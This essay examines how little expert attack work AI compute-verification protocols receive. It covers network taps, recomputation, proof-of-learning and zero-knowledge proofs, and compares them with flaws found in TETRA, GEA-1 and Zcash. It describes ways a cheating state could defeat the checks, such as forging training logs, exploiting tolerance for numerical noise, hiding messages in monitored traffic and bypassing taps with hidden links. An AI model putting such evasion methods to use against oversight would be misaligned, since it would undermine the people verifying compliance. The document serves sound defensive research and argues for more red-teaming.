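# Expert cryptanalysis for AI verification protocols with few users

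## What is an AI verification protocol, and why must outsiders try to break it?

An AI verification protocol is a procedure by which one party, the prover, proves to another, the verifier, a claim about training or running an AI model. The two could be a company and its regulator, but many designers have rival states in mind. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that under some agreements each state would both prove its own compliance and check the other's. People in the AI industry have also taken an interest in such tools. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo.

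One claim that a protocol might check is "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period". A cluster is a large group of AI chips that work together. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, whereas training produces a new model by changing the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. States that wanted to limit new models while still using existing ones would need to check a claim like this. Amodo's first example is a nearly identical claim, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference among what inspectors could verify now or soon.

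Some researchers doubt that inference-only use is the right thing to check. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* describes the inference-only problem in detail but says it does not seem well motivated. A state could also break an agreement without training anything, by running an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Still, the claim that chips are used only for inference is short, and proving it takes a lot of technical machinery.

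### From prover to verifier

The verifier cannot send engineers to inspect the servers, because the servers hold model weights, trade secrets and customers' conversations. The designs therefore rely on hashes. A hash function turns any file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string. A prover who hands over the hash of a record has committed to that record without showing it.

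*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that does this at the edge of a data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) follows a single request through a similar system. A user's prompt enters the cluster and the answer leaves over the same network link. A tap on the link hashes all traffic without sorting it by request. Both parties receive the hashes, and the prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sends out nothing else. The prover keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest that matches stretches of hashes to jobs.

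At any later date, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching plaintext into an isolated set of computers inside the prover's facility, where each party relies on its own machines. The machines check the plaintext against the hashes, run the declared job again, compare the outputs, and screen the job for compliance, including whether it was inference or training. If both sides' machines agree, they release a minimal verdict. A prover who cannot produce plaintext that fits the hash fails outright. If the re-run gives a different output, somebody has to investigate whether the cause was a lie or a technical fault.

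Random sampling reduces the work of verification. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier challenges *k* records at random, the chance of drawing at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges give a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of records, however much traffic the cluster carries.

This check does not establish the original claim, because the tap sits on the link to the outside world and the chips can still exchange data among themselves. A prover could train a model inside the cluster, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device blocks the export of the trained model, not the training. The verifier learns that nothing unexplained came out, but needs a further argument to conclude that only inference ran. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher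 and Thiergart (2024) describe one that they call compute accounting. The prover keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the register (partly by re-running some of the declared work), and the prover then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a large training run.

### What the protocol has to guarantee

A protocol is sound if it accepts a false claim only with negligible or stated small probability. In the sampling example, a prover who misreports 0.1% of its records escapes about 4% of the time, provided that every false record fails the check once the verifier draws it. If a flaw lets nine in ten forged records pass, the verifier catches the cheat with the same 3,200 challenges only about 27% of the time. If the flaw lets all of them pass, the verifier never catches the cheat, however many records it samples.

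Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim passes. This is hard to achieve because the same computation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes accepting a re-run whose numerical error stays under a threshold. A tight threshold will fail honest provers, and Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a violation. A loose threshold tolerates more noise, which a cheater can exploit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that this noise gives a cheater plausible deniability and can carry hidden messages inside traffic that the verifier monitors in full.

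*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "confidentiality" to mean protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft. Confidentiality is in tension with soundness, because evidence that would help the verifier may also reveal the prover's secrets.

### The main families

The verifier in the example uses recomputation, which means it has a sample of the declared work run again and compares the results. Some versions don't require an exact match. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of output, on the reasoning that better prediction leaves less room to smuggle information out.

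Proof-of-learning applies the same idea to training. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides the training run into segments and records the model's weights at the start and end of each. The trainer then commits to these checkpoints through a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes whose single top value fixes everything beneath it. After the commitment, a random draw selects the segments that the checker will re-run.

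A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data. A prover could use one to show that a committed model produced a given output while keeping the weights hidden. But *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as too expensive and too hard to deploy for routine training of large models, and Cankaya treats them as a "plan B".

In hardware attestation, a sealed-off part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, issues signed evidence of which code and model it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as near-term for inference, since the hardware is already in production and now has to be built into the products that customers use. The outlook is worse when the adversary is a state, and Scher and Thiergart caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough.

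Physical sensors measure the machine from outside, for instance through its power draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier with a tamper-proof power meter and an operator who controls the workload, number formats and clock speeds. Even that meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran, so the analysis has to assume that it did and leave confirmation to methods such as recomputation or zero-knowledge proofs.

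### Where a flaw can sit

A flaw may lie in a primitive, a basic cryptographic building block such as a hash function or a cipher. If a prover could construct two records with the same hash, it could commit to the traffic of a training run and later produce a harmless chat log with the same hash.

Perhaps more often, the protocol fails even though the primitives it combines are secure. Many proof-of-learning checks re-run a stretch of training and measure only the distance between the resulting weights and those the prover declared. *OVIG* notes that attackers can exploit generous margins on that distance, especially as the stretches get longer. Such attacks don't require breaking a hash function. The order of steps also matters. If the prover in *SciCheck* learned which segments the checker would draw before it committed to them, it could compute only those honestly and invent the rest.

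The implementation is the code and circuitry that carries out the protocol. A zero-knowledge system whose programmer left out one constraint will accept some false statements, even if the design paper is entirely correct. Cankaya wants the network taps to be minimal and non-programmable so that there is little to get wrong or attack.

A protocol can also fail at the link between the evidence and the physical machine. A flawless proof about the traffic on one cable is useless if the prover has a second cable, so Cankaya and colleagues have to assume physical monitoring that forces all traffic through their device. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that report their own location and sign the report with a private key. Anyone who extracts the key can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The chip itself may also have been sabotaged. Cankaya describes sabotage that alters only the doping of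 the silicon, adds no gates, and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by his account they failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips.

Finding these flaws takes different kinds of experts. Cryptanalysis is the expert search for ways to defeat a cryptographic design, whether the primitive or the protocol, rather than for coding errors. An auditor who compares code with its specification will not notice that the specification is unsound, and a cryptanalyst may never check the cabinet for the second cable.

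### Why failed attacks count as evidence

Engineers can test completeness by running honest cases and counting how many pass. They cannot test soundness this way, because it is a claim about every strategy a cheater might devise, and nobody can list those. Cryptographers say that anyone can design a cipher they cannot break themselves. Designers' failed attacks on their own protocol are likewise weak evidence of soundness, since they tested the attacks they had thought of and probably built the protocol to stop exactly those.

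A security proof shows that anyone who can break the protocol, using only the abilities that a stated model gives an attacker, could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof assumes that the problem really is hard, that the model covers everything an attacker can do in practice, and that the code and hardware match the mathematics.

The remaining evidence that a protocol is secure is the record of competent outsiders who tried to break it and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on who tried. Suppose a new protocol has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a strong team would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw drops to about 17%. If a weak team that would find the flaw only 10% of the time finds nothing, the chance drops only to about 47%. If nobody searches, it stays at 50%, but in all three cases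 the public sees a protocol with no known attacks.

### Why rivalry between states raises the stakes

The usual model of a cheating state is the covert adversary, who will exploit a gap but wants above all not to be caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the gain. Cankaya argues that this favours the verifier, because the cheater has to stay hidden every time and the verifier needs to catch it only once. He concedes, however, that a state can build a replica of the verification system, rehearse in secret, and use only the attacks that have proved reliable. Failed attempts on the replica have no diplomatic consequences. He replies that the attacker must still get through all the layers at once, with an exploit that open red-teaming (experts playing the attacker with permission) has missed, but this protection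 depends on how good the red-teaming is.

An academic who finds a flaw has good reason to publish it. A state may gain more by keeping quiet, since it can then break the agreement and still pass inspections. The verifier may also want to hide a confidentiality flaw, which would let it extract the prover's secrets. Where each state is both prover and verifier, a state has some reason to disclose a soundness flaw, because a rival that found the same flaw could use it to cheat, but it would be unwise to count on this. When thieves defeat a bank's security, somebody eventually notices the missing money, but a successful attack on a verification protocol produces exactly the record that the verifier hoped to see. The verifier can therefore rely on a warning only if public researchers find the flaw before a state finds it in secret.

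### What makes a protocol niche

A niche protocol is one with few users, few specialists and little professional reward for attacking it. AES, by contrast, is a cipher that the US government adopted as a standard in 2001 and that now protects web traffic, phones and disks all over the world. Breaking it would make a cryptographer's career, and many have tried. The best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key, in the ordinary setting, is only about four times faster than trying every key, which is of no practical use. People trust AES partly because these attempts have failed, not just because of its design documents.

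AI verification protocols have nothing comparable, and their eventual users may be a handful of states and companies. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, to cover methods ranging from zero-knowledge proofs to analogue sensors rather than to attack any single protocol. Cankaya lists a shortage of people as one of the field's bottlenecks, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a survey that rates adversarial testing among the field's least developed parts.

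## How much expert attack work do these protocols receive today?

Nobody publishes a count of the hours skilled people spend trying to break AI verification protocols. The available indicators are the number of people in the field, their own views on how far adversarial testing has come, and the attacks outsiders have published. These miss secret work, such as any done by intelligence agencies.

### The people in the field

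The field is about six years old. Amodo traces it to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3 came out, in which researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called on experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make AI development verifiable. The response has been modest. Perrigo (2026) still wrote of "a small group of engineers" in an August TIME article, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

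Just over 100 people attended the AViD workshop, which is the best available headcount. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety held the workshop in San Francisco on 17 May 2026, alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading academic conference on computer security. FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists funders as well as researchers and engineers among the participants, so the number who could attack a protocol was smaller.

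The AViD workshop's organisers list eleven speakers. Seven worked at universities, two at research institutes, one at the AI developer Anthropic and one at a philanthropic funder. Some are accomplished attackers. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic is known for breaking published defences of machine-learning models, and Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute has a record of physical attacks on chips. At AViD, though, Tajik presented defensive work on detecting tampering. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes no talk that presents an attack on a named protocol, but it omits the talks of several speakers, including Carlini, so this is only a hint about where the effort goes.

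The workshop's agenda lists 18 research questions in five areas, and most of them are also about design. Adversaries appear throughout, but mainly as something designers have to allow for. Two of the questions are directly about testing. The first is how to evaluate verification mechanisms against evasion, spoofing and hidden computation. The second is which benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks and datasets this evaluation would need, which suggests that the field has no standard ones yet.

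Some claims also receive more attention than others. Participants spent a good deal of time on how to prove which version of a model is running. The organisers consider this tractable with current methods and commercially useful, since a developer may want the same proof to protect against tampering by its own staff. They list assurance about training, including evidence of how much computation a developer used, as a direction for future research. An agreement between rival states would probably depend most on this assurance about training, but it has fewer obvious customers.

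Much of the remaining effort goes into building these systems. After the workshop, Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to develop prototypes. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with a recomputation method called DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, and its engineers also work on power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) puts Lucid's staff at about 50, an unconfirmed figure from a weak source. Even if the figure is right, most of those people presumably build things. When Amodo invites newcomers into the field, it asks for many more teams to develop their own reference architectures, but not for teams to attack existing ones.

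Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), blames the lack of a shared vision as well as the shortage of people, and thinks clear goals would help with hiring and fundraising. He published his own system overview as a draft, hoping experts would correct its wrong assertions. He says the section on threats is under-developed and would benefit most from people who know cybersecurity. That section defines what an attacker can do, so every later security claim depends on it. He thanks three people for comments on the previous version. Two of them, Aaron Scher and Mauricio Baker, each led a survey of verification methods discussed earlier. They are well qualified to comment, but people who have worked on the same problem from the same assumptions tend to overlook the same flaws.

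If ten of the hundred or so people at AViD each spent a fifth of an 1,800-hour working year on attacks, they would supply 3,600 expert-hours a year, equivalent to two full-time people. The number of people and the share of their time are both guesses, and the true figure could be several times higher or close to zero. Even ten full-time attackers would have to divide their effort among zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, proof-of-learning, hardware attestation and physical sensors, and few people can attack more than one or two of these well.

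The neighbouring subject of side channels gets far more attention. Side channels are unintended signals, such as radio emissions or timing, that leak information from a machine. Researchers studied them long before AI verification was a concern, and many people still look for new ones. But these researchers usually aim to steal a key from a device, while a cheating prover wants to get the results of undeclared work past a monitor. Some of their findings apply to AI verification, but someone still has to work out which ones.

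### What the field says about its own testing

Amodo also produces a Verification SITREP, a status report that grades progress on the parts of a recomputation system. According to Lucid Computing's summary of the grades, the algorithms have progressed significantly, but four other parts are "not on track": security of the recomputation servers, reporting of results, assurance about network tap installation, and physical security with its audits. Red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

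Lucid has a motive for stressing this gap, since it is setting up an adversarial testbed to help close it. But Amodo assigned the grades, and it is building its own recomputation pilot. Amodo would look better if it could report that people had tried and failed to defeat the method, which makes its admission easier to believe. The grades cover only systems based on recomputation, so they don't show how much testing zero-knowledge proofs or hardware attestation have had.

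The sampling figures in the previous section assume that every false record fails the check once the verifier draws it. The missing red-teaming would test whether that assumption holds when the person writing the false records has studied the check.

The grade may already be out of date. Amodo, writing after July 2026, describes Lucid Computing's testbed as already in operation, with a government-funded red team that controls the test plan. Lucid lists attacks such as substituted firmware, spoofed attestation, false power readings, covert network routes and physical tampering. These require skills in electronics and networks. They could expose serious faults in a working installation, but they would not settle whether the protocol's rules are sound in principle, which is what a cryptanalyst would examine.

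### What happened to proof-of-learning

Attacks on proof-of-learning are unusually well documented, and their dates give some idea of how quickly outsiders can respond. In March 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* that a trainer could log a training run and use the log to prove it had done the work. They argued from experiments that forging a log would take at least as much work as honest training.

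In August 2021 Zhang and colleagues, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed that a cheater could produce a proof that passed with much less computation than honest training. In August 2022 Fang and colleagues, in a paper now called *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that forgery took even less computation and worked across many settings of the check. In July 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a successor, proof-of-training-data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They reported that it caught all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature. They tested it against single attacks, so their results don't show how well it would work against a cheater who combined several.

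The first published attack took about five months. That is fast, and it is evidence that people outside a verification project sometimes examine its work, since Zhang's team had no part in the original design. But the target was prominent, because the original paper had appeared at IEEE S&P, the conference AViD was later co-located with. It also suited skills that many people had. Zhang and colleagues came from machine-learning security, a busy research area whose members regularly publish attacks on one another's defences. Breaking it also led to a paper at a top venue, as their attack appeared at IEEE S&P a year after the original paper. Researchers have much less reason to attack a network tap described in a non-profit's working draft.

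Most of the protocol's original designers worked on the second attack. Fang and colleagues judged the earlier attacks either hard to reproduce or effective only against weakened versions of the check, which a verifier could block by changing its settings. For about a year, a reader might reasonably have thought that proof-of-learning needed only some adjustment, until the second attack showed otherwise. The designers deserve credit for publishing against their own work, but a verifier can't count on other designers to do the same. These were academics who could publish the break as a new result. A firm that sells a protocol, or a government whose treaty depends on one, would lose a good deal by announcing that it does not work.

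Five months is also not a reliable estimate of how long outsiders normally take to find a flaw in such a protocol. The time depends on how much effort people put in and how hard the flaw is to find. Jia and colleagues gave up cryptographic guarantees so that their method could handle large models, and they supported its security with experiments, so one counterexample was enough to refute their argument. Finding a flaw in a zero-knowledge system with a formal security proof might take far more hours from a much smaller group of people. Proof-of-learning is also well known because somebody broke it, and the comparison leaves out protocols that nobody examined.

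Researchers have continued to work on the idea since. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training behaves. Some designers have responded by setting weaker goals. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao et al., 2024) aims only to make cheating unprofitable for a prover who responds to money, which is a doubtful goal when the prover is a state. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses the numerical differences between machines that force a checker to be lenient. *SciCheck* and *OVIG*, both from 2026 and discussed earlier, also try to check training without repeating all of it.

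A separate group of researchers has worked on zero-knowledge proofs of training, among them Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Boneh and Katz are both prominent cryptographers, so the subject has attracted the right expertise, but they approached it as designers. A cryptographer who spends a year on a new proof system will, as a by-product, learn the weaknesses of older ones and may report some of them.

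Researchers still disagree about whether any of this counts as a working tool. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that no technical primitive for verifying training exists, so regulators depend on what companies report about themselves. They are introducing their own method, which gives them some interest in describing the field as empty. But taken literally, their statement means that neither proof-of-learning nor its successors have yet produced something a regulator could use.

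### Outside analyses of current protocols

Three newer protocols verify inference. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) and *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) use recomputation that tolerates small numerical differences.

The table below compares these three with proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data. An outside analysis is a published attempt by people other than the designers to defeat the named protocol. General criticism of a whole family and speed comparisons do not count. The entries come from the papers that introduced the protocols and the published exchange over proof-of-learning, not from a systematic search of later literature, so "not established" means that outside analyses may exist.

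| Protocol | First published | Intended claim | Designers' own evidence | Outside analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | March 2021 | The prover did the work of training this model | Experiments, then a broad attack by most of the designers (Fang and colleagues) | One attack (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Proof-of-training-data | July 2023 | This model came from the declared data and training procedure | Experiments against known attacks, one at a time | Not established |
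| zkLLM | April 2024 | A committed model produced this output | Security proof and performance tests | Not established |
| TOPLOC | January 2025 | The provider ran the declared model on the declared prompt | Detection experiments | Not established |
| DiFR | November 2025 | This output came from the declared model and settings | Detection experiments | Not established |

The designers' tests are useful, but they mostly measure whether a protocol detects ordinary substitutions and errors, not whether it withstands expert attack. Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every unauthorised change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their experiments, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on simulated bugs and on models running in lower-precision number formats. These tests suit a customer who suspects a provider of quietly serving a cheaper model, but such a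 provider may not have designed its outputs to pass the check. A state that had studied the protocol for a year would design its outputs to pass, so perfect detection in these tests is little evidence that the protocol would catch a state.

zkLLM has a stronger kind of support, because its designers offer a security proof, though the proof does not extend to their code. The notes that accompany that code warn that it has not had a security audit and is not ready for industrial use, which is normal for academic software and entirely proper to disclose.

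Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, also put it to use in 2025, checking work from machines the company did not control while training a model called INTELLECT-2. Such use draws some hostile attention, since a contributor who can pass the check without doing the work saves money. But a contributor who found a way to cheat would want to keep it private, so a long run without reported cheating would not show that nobody had found one.

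Some criticism of these protocols is indirect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* objects to tolerating numerical noise, and this objection applies in principle to any check that accepts near matches, including TOPLOC and DiFR. It is a reason for caution, but it does not establish how much a cheater could hide from either protocol at its actual settings. To find out, someone would have to spend weeks trying to get a false claim past a particular version of the protocol.

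## Why do some specialised systems go unexamined for years?

Cryptanalysts decide whether to spend those weeks based on what else they could do with the time. They seldom explain in print why they chose one target over another, and nobody records the designs they glanced at and passed over. Anyone who wants to understand the choice has to infer it from remarks in a handful of papers and from who funded the work.

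### How a cryptanalyst chooses a target

Academic cryptanalysts need results that a conference will accept, and conferences are more likely to accept a break than an account of six months of failed attempts. Researchers therefore have to guess before they start whether a target will produce a publishable result. This is inference, but it would help explain why famous ciphers attract them. An attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds can make a respectable paper, while partial progress against an obscure protocol may interest nobody.

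Cryptanalysts tend to gain more prestige from studying systems that more people depend on. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, justify their work on TETRA, a radio standard for police and emergency services, by its wide use and the sensitivity of what its users say over it. Other cryptanalysts care less about wide use. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, attacked two ciphers that protected mobile data in the early 2000s. They call the ciphers' wide use an additional motivation and regard their main contribution as technical.

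Researchers have to weigh these rewards against the effort of learning the design and building tools to attack it. Both took Amzaleg and Dinur fairly little effort. They learned the ciphers from an earlier team's paper, which was then the only public specification. Both ciphers combine the outputs of several internal registers with XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, and other cryptographers had already developed algorithms for problems with this structure. By adapting those algorithms, Amzaleg and Dinur cut the memory needed to break GEA-1 by a factor of about 8,000 and recovered keys on a laptop in an average of 2.5 hours.

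Access to hardware can determine which device a team attacks. Meijer and colleagues began with radio firmware found on amateur radio forums. On some models the ciphers seemed to be built into the chip, and the team avoided those because reverse engineering a chip takes much more time and money. They chose a Motorola radio that ran the ciphers in software.

Legal risk also puts some researchers off. ETSI, the European standards body behind TETRA, gave out the ciphers only under non-disclosure agreements, so a researcher who signed could see them but not publish freely. Meijer and colleagues observe that such restrictions probably hamper scientists more than they hamper attackers willing to break the law. The team instead extracted the ciphers from a radio, by a method they say was legal.

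Funders can give researchers a reason to examine a system that otherwise offers them little reward. The German research cluster that supported the first GEA-1 analysis aims at security against large-scale attackers, above all states, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021). A verification protocol between rival states would seem to fit that aim. Shielded Labs, a non-profit that funds work on the cryptocurrency Zcash, hired a researcher in 2026 for a narrower purpose. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) gives the goal as finding vulnerabilities before malicious actors do.

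### The appeal of an easy paper

Neglect can also attract cryptanalysts to a design. An unexamined system may still contain elementary mistakes, and a student who finds one gets a publication without having to outdo decades of work on AES. Proof-of-learning attracted machine-learning security researchers in this way. Amzaleg and Dinur accepted that their attacks had no immediate practical implications, since phones were already supposed to have dropped GEA-1. They still published within a year of the first analysis, because they thought the designs were interesting and the techniques were new.

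Students also studied TETRA. The earlier work that Meijer and colleagues list includes a master's thesis, a doctoral thesis and a paper on the authentication protocol, all from 2013. These and other studies covered jamming, misconfigured networks, cloned radios and the published parts of the protocol, but Meijer and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of the ciphers. Newcomers looking for a result that takes little effort will naturally start with what they can read and test at a desk, so the parts of a system that take more work to examine can go unstudied even while papers about it accumulate.

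### Four discoveries and who paid for them

The table covers TETRA, GEA-1 and two separate flaws in Zcash, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much.

| System | In use from | Flaw found | Flaw made public | Who looked | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TETRA radio encryption | Standardised in 1995 | By December 2021 | 2023 | Three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm | NLnet Foundation, with European Commission money |
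| GEA-1 | Designed in 1998, widely deployed in the early 2000s | Partly by August 2011, fully by June 2021 | June 2021 | Eight researchers in Germany, France and Norway | German and French public research funds |
| Zcash, original proof system | October 2016 | 1 March 2018 | 5 February 2019 | A cryptographer at the company behind Zcash | The company, as his employer |
| Zcash, Orchard pool | May 2022 | 29 May 2026 | June 2026 | A security researcher hired to look | Shielded Labs |

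The TETRA date comes from *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer, 2023), and the Zcash launch date comes from The Hacker News (2019). The 2011 entry for GEA-1 refers to a partial analysis that its author did not release.

### Secret ciphers: TETRA and GEA-1

Getting the TETRA ciphers out of the radio took skills that have little to do with cryptanalysis. The radio stored the ciphers in encrypted form and decrypted them only inside a trusted execution environment. Meijer and colleagues first exploited a programming error in the radio's command interface, which let them run their own code on its main processor. The memory protection between the radio's two processors was off, so they could also overwrite the software on the second one. From there they sent chosen data to the trusted execution environment and timed the decryption. The timings depended on which entries of a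 lookup table the decryption used, and after thousands of measurements the team could work out the AES key that protected the ciphers.

Some of the weaknesses they then found were crude. Somebody had deliberately weakened TEA1, the TETRA cipher approved for general use worldwide, and Meijer and colleagues say that anyone who knew the algorithm could intercept its traffic with very few resources. A search lasting about 16 seconds on a single graphics card broke the scheme that hides users' identities. In TEA3, a cipher for emergency services outside Europe, a table that would normally contain every value exactly once contains one value twice and lacks another. The two values differ by a single bit, which suggests a mistake. Meijer and colleagues could not say how it affects the cipher's security, but a cryptanalyst who saw the table in the 1990s would probably have asked about it.

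Secrecy also hid a mistake in how the parts fit together. A TETRA radio and its network each contribute a random challenge, and from these and a shared secret they derive two halves of a session key. Outsiders could not know that the final step combines the halves with XOR, or that the two derivations differ only in that one reads an input backwards. An attacker posing as the network can choose an input that reads the same in both directions. If the attacker can also predict the radio's challenge and uses the same value for its own, the two halves are identical and the XOR produces a key of all zeros. The key's security therefore depends entirely on the radio's random numbers being hard to predict. The specifications do not state this requirement, and the Motorola radio derived its random numbers only from a clock. Meijer and colleagues rate the severity as low because the attacker still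 cannot read traffic between the radio and the real network.

Secrecy doesn't fully explain why flaws in TETRA went unexamined. One of the most serious lets an active attacker recover keystream, the string of bits that a cipher mixes with a message to hide it, and researchers could have inferred this flaw from public documents. Meijer and colleagues speculate that the closed nature of TETRA security put people off looking. They also note that TETRA equipment is hard to obtain, which makes an attack harder to confirm and disclose. If they are right, publishing a specification may not attract many analysts unless a working system is also available to them.

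In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, ETSI's representative explains that the designers made each cipher for a specific purpose and within export-control rules. That may explain why some users got a weaker cipher, but those users had no way to find out how much weaker it was.

Events after 2023 suggest that a dramatic disclosure does not necessarily attract new researchers. Meijer and colleagues had said that analysing TETRA's end-to-end encryption, an extra layer for the most sensitive conversations, would be a major contribution, and they released their tools in the hope that research would gain momentum. Two years later, Black Hat's *2 Cops 2 Broadcasting* (2025) announced the first public analysis of that layer, by the same team. They had reverse engineered another radio, made by Sepura. One variant of the encryption cut its 128-bit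 key to 56 bits, according to Bokslag (2025). Other groups may have tried and failed in the meantime without leaving a public trace.

An anonymous source gave the GEA-1 team the cipher and its successor, GEA-2, so they did not have to break into a device to get them. The team first checked that the ciphers were genuine. Two of GEA-1's three internal registers should together be able to start in any of 2^64 states, but the team found that they can start in only 2^40, which makes the search for a key about 17 million times shorter. In their experiments with random designs, such a property was about as unlikely to arise by chance as getting six correct numbers in the German lottery twice in a row. They concluded that the designers had weakened GEA-1 on purpose, and Amzaleg and Dinur say the reason was presumably the strict export rules of 1998.

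In *GPRS Intercept*, a talk at a hackers' camp ten years earlier, Nohl and Melette (2011) had already presented ways to eavesdrop on mobile data. Nohl had also analysed the encryption, but Softpedia's *Researchers Claim GPRS Traffic Can Easily Be Intercepted* quotes him as saying that this part would be "presented but not released", to give operators time to strengthen their networks. This warned operators but left other cryptanalysts without a specification to work from. ETSI barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the Bochum team still found it in current Android and iOS phones in 2021.

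GEA-1's weakness was therefore unknown mainly to the public. Its designers presumably knew of it from the start, and Amzaleg and Dinur do not rule out that intelligence agencies broke the ciphers in practice with techniques like theirs. A state that helped to design an AI verification protocol could likewise know privately where the protocol is weak.

### A published proof system: Zcash

Zcash had no such secrecy. Its original proof system came from a paper published in 2014, and other projects built on Zcash's code. An attacker who broke the proof system could have created coins at will. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, puts the capital at risk in the billions of dollars.

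The flaw was in the setup procedure, which generates public values that the prover and verifier both rely on. By mistake, the procedure in the 2014 paper also generated some values that an honest prover never uses. A cheating prover who had them could bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. The files distributed to Zcash users left these values out, but the published transcript of the setup ceremony, which several parties had carried out jointly, included them. Anyone who had the transcript and understood the flaw could have counterfeited coins.

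Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zerocoin Electric Coin Company, noticed the mistake the night before he was due to present a paper at a conference on the joint setup, which followed the flawed procedure closely. So the discovery came from a specialist who was paid to understand this proof system and happened to be going over it again.

Others had examined the system and missed the flaw. According to the Electric Coin Company's disclosure (2019), Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research analysed the 2014 paper in 2015 and found a different mistake. Parno also noted that the scheme had no security proof and relied mainly on its similarity to an older scheme that had one. The company's cryptographers later tried to write the missing proof and still did not find the flaw. Outside auditors and engineers at other projects also missed it, and similar flaws turned up in two other published proof systems.

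People did examine the scheme, then, but the company said that finding the flaw took a level of sophistication "that very few people possess". It had an interest in saying so, because the same claim supported its assurance that no criminal had found the flaw first. Still, the explanation is believable, because Parno came close to finding the flaw and an attempt at a proof failed. Another possible cause, though this is inference, is that most readers wanted to use or extend the scheme, so they had little reason to recheck a setup procedure that came from respected designers and resembled one with a proof.

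Users learned of the flaw eleven months after Gabizon did. Only four people at the company knew about it until an upgrade removed it on 28 October 2018, and they hid their reason for removing the transcript by saying it had been deleted by accident. The company reported that it had seen no sign of counterfeiting in the total value of the affected pool of coins. This check would catch a counterfeiter only if they withdrew more than honest users had left in the pool, and most verification protocols lack even a check this limited.

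Orchard is a newer pool of hidden coins with a different proof system. Taylor Hornby found that its rules failed to constrain one value, so a multiplication check accepted false inputs. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) quotes the head of a Zcash development team, who blames the handwritten rules and says the underlying cryptography was intact. Normal use could not have revealed the flaw. zkSecurity, who audited Orchard, explain that an honest prover's values always agree with each other, so a missing constraint of this kind makes no difference until somebody cheats.

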